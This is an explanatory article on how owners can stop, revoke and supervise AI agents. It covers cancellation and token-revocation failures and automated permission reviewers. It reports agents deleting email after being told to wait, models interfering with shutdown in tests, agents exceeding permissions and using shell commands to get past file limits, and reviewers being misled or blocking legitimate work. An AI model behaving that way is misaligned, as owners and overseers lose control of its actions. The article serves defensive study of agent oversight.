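Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question repeated the instruction, so the model could agree that she had given it even if, as she explained, compaction had removed the original. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent also promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise is also text in the conversation, so a later compaction could remove it too.

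The public account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer acknowledged that all of it might be fake. Her explanation is plausible, though, because Anthropic warns Claude Code users that early instructions can be lost in the same way. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had done so well on the test inbox.

### Telling an agent to stop and making it stop

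Yue first told the agent to wait for approval, and later told it to stop. These instructions were all messages to a language model, which receives a new message only when the harness passes it on. If the deletion loop was running inside a single shell command, nothing she typed could have reached the model until that command finished. Even after reading a message, the model could still fail to act on it.

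PC Gamer quotes a reply on X claiming that "stop" on its own would have made OpenClaw abort its current task, and that Yue would have needed to repeat it for each task in the queue. If this is right, OpenClaw's harness treats the word alone as a command and carries it out without passing it to the model. "Stop don't do anything" would then have been handled as an ordinary message, which few people in a panic would guess.

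Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, which is another reason not to rely on the model's cooperation.

An agent can keep a permission after its owner has withdrawn it. Many agents store facts and rules in a long-term memory, and when a new rule contradicts an old one, the memory system may mark the old one as invalid without deleting it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five such systems a withdrawn policy and its replacement. None of the five enforced the withdrawal by default. Searches returned the old policy ranked above the new one, and it led agents to take the unsafe action. If an owner tells her agent that it can pay invoices without asking and later changes her mind, the agent might still pay them without asking.

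Stopping an agent completely can require action at several layers:

| What the owner does | Who enforces it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a message telling the agent to stop | The model, if it reads the message and complies | Everything |
| Presses a stop button or ends the process | The harness or the operating system | Helper agents, scheduled jobs and work on other machines |
| Withdraws a credential | The service that accepts it | Tokens already issued, other credentials and work the service has already accepted |
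| Cancels helper agents and scheduled jobs | Whoever runs each of them | Any that she doesn't know about |
| Asks another service to cancel a request | That service | The request, if it is too late to cancel |

### When a cancelled action happens anyway

Ending every process on a machine, as Yue did, is drastic, but it reliably stops work on that machine. Most agents offer something gentler, such as a stop button that cancels the current task. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how well cancellation works in six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

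Khan wrote small test programs with no language model in them, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each program started an action that added an entry to a record when it took effect. Khan cancelled the run while the action was in progress and checked whether the entry appeared after the framework reported the cancellation.

In all six frameworks, at least one kind of action still took effect after cancellation. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. The framework stopped waiting for the thread but left it running. When the tool used Python code that can be interrupted, cancellation worked in all three frameworks where Khan tried it. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, the equivalent code kept running.

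Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A job that regularly reported back received the cancellation and did nothing further, while an otherwise identical job that never reported back went ahead. Whether "Stop" works therefore depends on how a developer wrote each tool, which the owner pressing the button cannot know.

The damage is usually limited to the action in progress, which is a minor problem if the agent is sending one email but could affect the whole inbox if it is running a command that loops through every message.

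Refusing a permission prompt can fail in a similar way. A model sometimes requests several actions in one step. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before acting, the prompt paused only its own branch of the work, and an action on a parallel branch took effect while the person was still deciding. In one demonstration, a web request went out 512 milliseconds before the test program refused it.

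To see whether real models trigger this problem, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen to provoke it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate varied from none of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, the models Khan tested mostly made changes one at a time, so the problem is probably much rarer in ordinary use. Public bug reports show that people run into some of these failures. One describes a workflow built with LlamaIndex that ran to the end after its user cancelled it.

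Khan's remedy is to route every action through a separate gate outside the framework, which refuses anything the owner has stopped or rejected. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs let such an action through. The gate can't stop an action that takes another route.

A harness also needs to report accurately to the model what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which the user pressed Stop while a permission prompt was open, and the harness reported to the model that the user had denied the action and that it shouldn't retry. If the user resumes the task later, the agent may avoid an action she never refused. According to the study, a stopped harness should start no new tool calls or model requests, close open permission prompts, and stop the helper agents working on the task. The study tested these requirements, but one stop test of its own harness failed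 once in ten grouped runs, and the cause remains unknown.

### Withdrawing a credential

If the agent is running somewhere its owner can't reach, she can ask the services it uses to stop accepting its credentials. Unlike a stop button, this can also block helper agents she doesn't know about, if they depend on the same credential. How quickly it works depends on the type of credential.

Under OAuth 2.0, a program often holds two tokens. It sends the access token with each request, and uses the refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out how a program can cancel either token. The program sends the token to the authorization server that issued it. The server checks that the token belongs to that program, invalidates it and replies with a success code. The standard requires servers to support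 cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support cancelling access tokens.

Access tokens are harder to cancel because of how services check them. Some are reference numbers, so a service has to look up what they permit on the authorization server. Once that server has cancelled the token, the next request fails. Others are self-contained and carry their permissions, expiry time and a digital signature that proves they are genuine. A mail service can check the signature without contacting the authorization server, so it may accept a token that has been cancelled. If an owner withdraws the refresh token, the agent can't get another access token, but the one it already has may work until it expires.

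A success code in reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the access token has stopped working. AuthHero, an open-source login system, uses self-contained access tokens that it doesn't store. According to its documentation page *RFC 7009*, AuthHero answers a request to cancel one of these tokens with the success code but doesn't look the token up. The token keeps working until it expires at its normal time.

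The procedure also relies on the program holding the token to ask for the token to be cancelled. If the owner no longer trusts an agent that holds a token, she should instead withdraw the permission at the service itself, usually in her account settings.

### One-hour tokens and five-minute tokens

Suppose an agent is deleting ten emails a minute through a mail service that accepts self-contained tokens, and its owner revokes the refresh token at 14:10. If the agent's current access token was issued at 14:00 and lasts an hour, the agent can delete 500 more emails in the remaining 50 minutes. If the token was issued at 14:08 and lasts five minutes, the agent can delete 30 more in the remaining three minutes.

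On average, an owner who withdraws the refresh token at a random moment does so halfway through the life of the current access token. The table compares this with checking every request, assuming that the agent works around the clock and renews its token only when it expires:

| Arrangement | Average time left | Longest time left | Average further deletions | Requests to the authorization server per day |
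|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 30 min | 60 min | 300 | 24 |
| Five-minute token | 2 min 30 s | 5 min | 25 | 288 |
| Check on every use | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | 14,400 |

Checking a token every time it is used delays the owner's agent only slightly, but it puts a much heavier load on the service. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, the agent waits an extra 12 minutes a day. With a million agents like hers, the authorization server would handle about 167,000 checks a second, compared with about 3,300 renewals a second for five-minute tokens. If that server fails, the mail service has to either refuse every request or accept tokens it can't check.

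Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe a user who asks one agent to plan a holiday. That agent gives tokens more limited than its own to other agents, which book flights and hotels. If each token identifies the one it came from, an airline can check the whole chain before accepting a booking, and the user can stop every agent by cancelling the first token. The check takes longer as the chain grows. They argue that the extra delay is usually worth it, but they also suggest alternatives, including five-minute tokens. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't measure these delays.

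An owner may not know which tokens her agent holds. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft standard, would let an authorised system ask for all of a user's tokens to be cancelled at once, identifying her by something like an email address. This could be useful in an emergency, but it would also disconnect her calendar, her phone's mail app and anything else that uses the same login. None of this helps with a long-lived API key, which works until somebody withdraws it.

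### How to tell when a revocation is complete

In a large organisation, agents may reach their tools through many gateways, which are programs that check whether each call is allowed. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the permissions so that it does not have to contact a central server for every call. When someone withdraws a permission, the change has to reach every copy.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

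| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied it and confirmed |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

They call the revocation of a permission e complete over an observation period W if

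Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

The formula excludes stages C1 to C3 because they show that a revocation is progressing, but not that any gateway has changed its behaviour. The records up to C3 can be identical for a revocation that every gateway applies and one that a single gateway misses.

The researchers deliberately created this situation. They set up eight gateways and two receivers, with each receiver responsible for passing notices to four gateways. The system ran on 16 rented machines. They sent 225 tool calls through the gateways, each of which would create one file or one database row if a gateway allowed it. To find out which calls had taken effect, they counted the files and rows themselves instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

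Each round of the experiment had three phases. In the first, the revocation travelled normally. In the second, a network rule blocked one receiver from contacting its four gateways, while everything else kept working. In the third, the researchers removed the rule and let the notice through. They ran 30 rounds, alternating the order of the first two phases, and repeated the experiment on a second set of machines.

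With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls every time. When the network rule was active, 112 of the 225 calls took effect in every round, even though the receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation. After the researchers removed the rule, the gateways again refused every call.

The failure rate was 49.78% because the researchers assigned 112 of the calls to the four disconnected gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that a revocation can look successful to the sender while half of the gateways don't apply it, and that revocation works well when the notice gets through.

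A smaller test used a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, another older OpenAI model. The researchers withdrew the agent's authority after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When it didn't reach them, the agent made 344 further calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. The agent completed very few of its tasks in any condition, so these numbers are weak evidence about agents doing useful work.

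Someone with one agent and one mail account has far fewer places where a revocation can fail. But she may still see a message such as "Access removed" that reflects only C0. She could check whether the service refuses the old credential, although this would test only one route. Liu and colleagues point out that even their own definition covers only the gateways on the list, for a limited time.

### Helper agents, queues and scheduled jobs

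An agent can start work that can continue without it. It might ask a helper agent to finish part of the task, schedule a command for midnight, or leave a message in a queue for another program to handle. One example is the cloud job described in the previous section, which emailed wrong invoices.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an owner could wrongly believe she had stopped everything. Her agent reserves something with a provider and leaves a message in a queue to complete the order. She then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its process has ended. All three steps have worked, but the message is still in the queue, and a worker program on another machine picks it up and completes the order.

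Each of her observations proves less than she thinks. The confirmation shows only that a service accepted her request to cancel, and two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another guarantee only an attempt to cancel. The end of the process shows that one program on one machine has stopped. The revoked token can't authorise new requests, but the provider may not check it again before completing an order it has already accepted.

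Shutting down everything connected to the agent could also stop jobs the worker is handling for other people. Zhu and Wang instead trace each piece of pending work back to the permission that authorised it. When the owner withdraws a permission, every service involved installs a "fence", a check that rejects any action depending on that permission at the point where the action would take effect. Work that has a separate, valid permission can continue.

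The services also have to account for messages travelling between them. One service can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and another that it has received nothing, while a message from the first is still on its way to the second. Zhu and Wang therefore require the records of sent and received messages to match before they declare that the work has stopped. If a service can't provide the necessary evidence, the result is "indeterminate", however long the owner waits.

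They tested this with 17 simulated scenarios. When the system only cancelled the task, or only withdrew the permission at its source, an action that was already scheduled still took effect. When the system also used fences, they blocked the action. The simulation involved no real services. Many real services don't offer fences or the records that the method needs, so for now an owner would often get the answer "indeterminate".

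The overall revocation delay is the longest of the delays for all the separate ways in which the agent's authority can still have an effect:

r = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

For example, an owner might end the agent's process in ten seconds, wait 50 minutes for its access token to expire, and take two days to find a scheduled job that uses a different key. Her revocation delay is two days, or unlimited if she never finds the job.

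One way to shorten the search is to give the agent fewer permissions that outlast their purpose. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that automatically withdraws permissions as each part of a task ends. For example, an agent that needs to change two connected files starts with access to only one. When it reaches the second, it requests and receives temporary access. Portico withdraws that access as soon as the tests pass, so the owner doesn't have to remember to cancel it.

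In controlled tests, Portico rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after it had ended. A comparison system that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten. This difference is expected from the design. Both systems completed the same tasks, so withdrawing permissions early didn't get in the agent's way. The method depends on someone specifying in advance what each part of the task needs and when that part ends.

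Even then, an action that the system approves just before the permission ends can take effect afterwards. If several actions run at once, the system has to check the permission again immediately before each one takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examines the same problem with other evidence that can go out of date, such as an earlier approval or a saved copy of a web page. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studied eight agents in commercial or public use and showed on three systems that an approval could still authorise actions after the circumstances behind it had changed. Limiting each approval to actions that matched it more closely reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

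### What remains after everything has stopped

Suppose an owner has ended every process, cancelled every credential and found every scheduled job. The agent can do nothing more, but much of what it has already done may remain:

| What remains | What the owner can still try |
|---|---|
| Copied data | Ask whoever has it to delete it, and change any passwords it contains |
| Sent messages | Send a correction |
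| Published material | Take it down, though other people may have copies |
| New accounts and keys | Find each one and close it |
| Purchases | Cancel the order or return the goods |
| Requests with an unknown outcome | Ask the other service what happened |

Copies include anything the agent made from the data. If an owner withdraws access to a folder of medical letters, the agent can't open them again, but a summary it wrote last week may still be in its memory or in a report, even if the owner deletes the letters. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* also warns that a stored result can outlast access to its source.

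Accounts that an agent creates are more dangerous than most things it leaves behind because they can provide a way back in. At OpenAI in July, an administrator account created by an agent was still open hours after responders began stopping the test runs. Ending a process doesn't remove these accounts, and cancelling the agent's original token may leave their passwords working. An owner has to look for the accounts separately, and a log that records only commands may not show them.

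The owner may be able to reverse a purchase if the seller allows it, but agency law determines whether she has to pay for something her agent ordered before she revoked its authority. Sent messages are harder to deal with, because she can apologise or correct a mistake but the recipient has still read them.

An owner who stops an agent while it is waiting for a reply may not know whether its request was carried out. Suppose the agent instructs a bank to pay a supplier €400, and the owner ends the agent's process before the bank replies. The bank may have made the payment, rejected it or never received the instruction, and the agent's log shows only that it sent the request. If she pays again, the supplier may be paid twice, but if she doesn't, the bill may go unpaid.

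The owner should check with the bank before trying the payment again. Software can attach a unique number to each payment, so a bank that supports these numbers can recognise a repeated instruction and not pay twice. Without that protection, restarting the agent could cause a second payment. Khan found that both versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step from the beginning when they resumed after pausing for approval. If the agent had made a payment earlier in that step, it would make the payment again.

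## Can an automated reviewer stand in for the absent owner?

It is much easier to prevent a duplicate payment or a misdirected email than to fix one. A permission prompt can prevent either, but only if the owner is there to answer. An automated reviewer can answer at any hour, however many requests it has already handled. Whether it can replace the owner depends on what information it has and how well it can infer what she wanted.

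### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

When the agent proposes an action in Claude Code's auto mode, the harness first applies the owner's permission rules. It then allows actions that only read data, as well as edits to files in the working folder, except for sensitive files such as the settings of git or Claude Code. Anthropic exempts these edits from review because the owner can inspect them later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including running shell commands, making web requests and launching helper agents.

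By default, current versions use Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. It receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain text meant to manipulate the reviewer.

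This protection leaves the reviewer without some context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer can judge the script, because its text appeared in an earlier tool call. But if the agent runs `make clean` in a downloaded project that came with its own Makefile, the reviewer can't check what the command does, because the Makefile's contents would appear only in the tool results that the harness has removed.

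The reviewer works in two passes. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. In the second, it reasons about the actions it blocked and may release them. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second pass also released some actions that should have stayed blocked, raising the share of 52 real cases of overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%. An owner who is away might prefer the stricter first pass alone, since a wrongly blocked action usually means the agent has to try again, while a wrongly allowed one may be impossible to undo.

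To judge intent, the reviewer treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the owner says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts only as a question. The owner can set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", which holds until she lifts it. Anthropic explains that to lift a block, she has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't allow the agent to overwrite a branch's published history unless she also names the branch. Her approval normally covers one action.

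Helper agents need extra checks because the main agent writes their instructions, and inside the helper those instructions can look like the user's own request. The reviewer therefore examines the task before a helper starts, then each of its actions, then its report.

After a refusal, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and tries to find a safer way. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back the permission prompts. A scripted run may be unable to show prompts. Claude Code originally ended such a run when it reached either limit, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

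### How Codex's Auto-review decides

OpenAI relies on the sandbox first. In Codex's default mode, the agent can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without network access, and nobody reviews those actions. The agent has to ask permission to go beyond these limits. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a separate Codex agent instead of the owner.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, this reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It is supposed to refuse actions that could do serious damage, such as exposing secrets or deleting data, but it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. At its release in April 2026, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with reasoning set to low.

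The reviewer includes an explanation with each refusal. Inside OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of these refusals. The system stops a run after repeated refusals, partly to limit attempts to game the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
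| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the owner would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three. The snapshot illustrates how much interruption a reviewer can remove, but it doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The proportions also depend on the work and on how tightly the owner has restricted the sandbox.

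### Who gets a reviewer by default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the reviewer as a research preview that users had to switch on. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Administrators of enterprise accounts would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

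According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the default in Claude Code has covered every plan since version 2.1.283 and applies to interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. People who have saved a different default generally keep it. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval.

Scripted runs, the most thoroughly unattended work, also start with manual approval unless the owner chooses otherwise. Such a run often has nobody to ask, so Anthropic's harness denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's own software allows it. But if an owner starts an ordinary session and leaves it running overnight, the automated reviewer decides in her place without her having chosen it.

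OpenAI released Auto-review as an option beside manual approval and Full Access, and Michael and Roesner found it off by default in early summer.

### The vendors' own measurements

OpenAI tested its reviewer on synthetic cases of overreach, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible operations. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them. If it does equally well on real overreach, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes seven overreaching requests has about an even chance of getting at least one through.

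The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. OpenAI presents this as a measure of usability. It is weak evidence of safety, because those users may have clicked without reading, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

Anthropic compared real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A grading model scored the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, each from 0 to 10, and the difference remained at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

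These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the gap between them could appear even if both modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 24 of them. If the safety systems flagged every harmful session, plus enough harmless ones to bring the totals to 381 manual and 1,000 automated, harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones, even though the true rate was 0.24% in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

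The comparison wasn't randomised, so users' choice of mode can distort it too. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes how Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a mistake counts as serious harm, and the lower figure for automated review might partly reflect safer tasks.

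Still, the reviewer stops some dangerous actions. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. An owner who didn't know what the role allowed could easily have approved it.

Automated reviewers have had mixed results against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile content could make agents harm their users. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. Without the reviewer, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. With OpenAI's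 GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's reviewer, Auto-review, reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned this comparison, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### When the request is vague

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode on requests that leave room for overreach. One of its 128 prompts asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computing cluster. The permission covers only the user's own jobs for that ticket, but the cluster also has similar jobs belonging to other people. Other prompts concern old code branches, unhealthy services and outdated stored files.

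The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's permission, and auto mode let 115 of them through, or 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked some legitimate actions:

| | Overreach let through | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Actions the reviewer examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
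| File edits that skipped the reviewer | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Auto mode missed some of the overreach because it allows edits inside the project without review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly, and those edits went through automatically. The stored-file tasks account for 78 of the 115 misses, but auto mode also let through 64% of the overreach in the other three kinds of task.

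Ji and colleagues had Claude Opus score the actions against a fixed list of what each prompt allowed. A person who checked 50 of the scores agreed with 44. Scoring errors could therefore change the exact percentage, but they are unlikely to account for most of the misses.

Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so it excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues instead designed their tasks to place permitted and forbidden targets close together, and they warn against comparing the two figures directly. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Since Ji and colleagues' April 2026 paper, Anthropic has also changed the reviewer's default model and given it more information about the project.

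Even so, vague requests are common, and owners about to leave the machine probably write many of them. Across all 128 prompts, the agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks.

### Actions the reviewer can't judge

A reviewer can also examine an action and miss what it will do. Wu and colleagues compared six existing safeguards on tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool. Harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks, depending on the safeguard. Auto mode was one of the six, but the researchers used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the result doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

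Codex's reviewer has a larger blind spot by design, because it never reviews actions inside the sandbox, which made up 9,280 of the 10,000 in OpenAI's snapshot. The sandbox limits how far the damage can spread, but the owner's only copy of a file may be in the folder where the agent is allowed to work. An agent tidying that folder can delete `.env.old`, the file of live passwords in Qu and colleagues' example, without anyone's approval.

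Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could exploit this gap, or send the reviewer a request that looks harmless. Testers at OpenAI also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI is working on those cases but doesn't expect this kind of system to provide "deterministic guarantees". Anthropic similarly says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

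### Why people did better in Yan's experiment

Anthropic's reviewer stopped dangerous commands far more often than its 1,053 paid testers did. But in Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action blocked slightly more overreach than those with automated review (59.6% against 53.9%).

Anthropic's reviewer could block a command, while Yan's could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. Yan's reviewer referred all the overreach, so the two percentages compare how two groups of people answered the same seven questions. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, even if each answer is treated as independent.

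The findings conflict mainly on how well people judge requests, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, and more than a third of the actions they supervised were overreach, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous shell command among many routine ones. The people also differed. Yan excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own at risk.

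Yan's reviewer was useful for sorting, because it referred few of the necessary actions. But sorting helps only if somebody makes good decisions about the difficult cases, and an owner who is asleep can't answer.

### A night with only the reviewer

Some owners already rely on an automated reviewer for hours at a time. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 pm worked until 5 am and proposed three code changes for him to read in the morning. This is a good use of automated review because the agent was improving a measurable result and Zhou could reject its proposals. Engineers at Nuro also block the most dangerous commands outright.

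If the reviewer keeps refusing during such a night, the session returns to permission prompts and waits for an answer, which wastes time but is usually harmless. Claude Code has a separate rule for attempts to delete the most important folders, such as the owner's home folder. In auto mode, a terminal session shows a prompt for two minutes and then denies the deletion if nobody answers.

An absent owner can't carefully approve each action herself, so the automated reviewer should be compared with the alternatives she has. It is clearly better than letting the agent act unchecked, though the improvement may be small when her request is vague. If she can predict what the agent will need, allowing only a short list of actions is safer. The reviewer is most useful for work that she can't predict that well but can still undo.

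### Is it still the owner's consent?

An automated reviewer can arguably stand in for the owner, because people can delegate decisions. A manager who lets a deputy approve expenses up to a certain amount has agreed to the spending, even if she never sees the receipts. An owner can likewise choose automated review, add her own rules and switch it off. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, for example, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A reviewer that compares each action with the owner's request may also follow her wishes more closely than she would by clicking "allow" without reading.

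The opposite answer is that a model's guess about what the owner wants can't be her consent. A manager who appoints a deputy knows she has done so, but an owner who starts with the default may know only that a notice appeared, and silence isn't agreement under the GDPR's standard. Claude Code ignores a project's own settings if they would turn auto mode on, so a downloaded project can't make that choice for her. But the vendor writes most of the reviewer's rules and can change them in an update.

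The reviewer's mistakes support this objection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the published history, or treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

Agents make the same mistake when they interpret consent themselves. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of coding agents at work, the researchers asked the coordinating agent to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as permission to add four tasks to a plan the researchers had already approved. In another project, they approved deleting one batch of files, and the agent later deleted more files of the same kind, in two rounds, without asking.

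An owner can consent to having a reviewer decide for her, as long as she knows about it and understands roughly what it misses, but this doesn't mean she has agreed to each action it allows. If she asked the agent to delete a particular file, the reviewer is only confirming her decision. But if she asked it to "clean up", the reviewer has to decide what she meant, and it may be wrong. A log should therefore show whether the owner or the reviewer approved each action. Otherwise it will attribute the reviewer's decisions to her.

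The reviewer can also stop enforcing a limit that she did state. It rereads the conversation before each decision instead of saving "don't push" as a rule. If the harness condenses a long conversation and drops that message, the limit is lost, much as OpenClaw apparently lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait. For a limit that must hold, Anthropic tells owners to add a rule that denies the action.

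## Which limits hold when nobody is watching?

A rule that denies an action still applies when the owner is away, but a rule against `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. An absent owner needs limits on what a command does, however the agent writes it.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

The file-misuse study by Zhong and colleagues, which first appeared in April 2026, covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all of them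 and reviewed its work.

A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168, most often by doing something other than what the user wanted. The harness contributed to 218. In 77 of those, the agent used shell commands to get around limits on the harness's own file tools, for example by reading a blocked file with `cat`. User review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them the agent's actions ran on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear, and in six both were true.

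These figures don't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a complaint. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each tool and where they complain.

The collection is more useful for showing which kinds of harm a limit has to handle. Among the reports of harm or a working attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent. In the 80 auto-approved cases, the user got no prompt, so only a limit that works without the user's answer could have helped.

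### Walls around the agent

One common kind of sandbox builds a private view of the disk when the agent starts. A folder outside that view doesn't exist for the agent or for any program it launches, so trying to delete it with Python fails just as `rm` would. The sandbox can also cut off the network or restrict it to certain addresses.

A poorly configured sandbox interferes with the agent's work. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 reports partly to sandboxes that were too strict for legitimate tasks, too loose about the files inside them, or both. Some of these sandboxes blocked test suites and project builds. If the folders an agent can access are fixed at launch, an agent that needs another folder overnight has to wait for someone to restart it. Some harnesses offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, but this brings back the permission prompt. Sandboxing also leaves the files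 inside the sandbox exposed to the agent.

A model might also escape its sandbox. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) cites research on models' growing ability to do this as a reason for offering small virtual machines, which use the computer's hardware to enforce a stronger boundary.

Operating systems have long checked which accounts may open each file, so an agent with its own account can't open the owner's private files even if its harness has no rules. The computer's records can also show which actions came from the agent's account. The owner has to share each folder the agent needs, and the agent can't use her existing logins to websites and programs. These restrictions are inconvenient, but they provide much of the protection. If she signs the agent in to her email, the separate account doesn't limit what the agent sends.

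### How Windows does it

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced separate standard accounts for agents, available through a setting that is off by default. In the first preview, turning on the setting gave agents read and write access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. A preview build in December 2025 let owners choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reported that this choice covered all six folders together. An owner who wanted an agent to sort her pictures therefore also had to let it read her documents.

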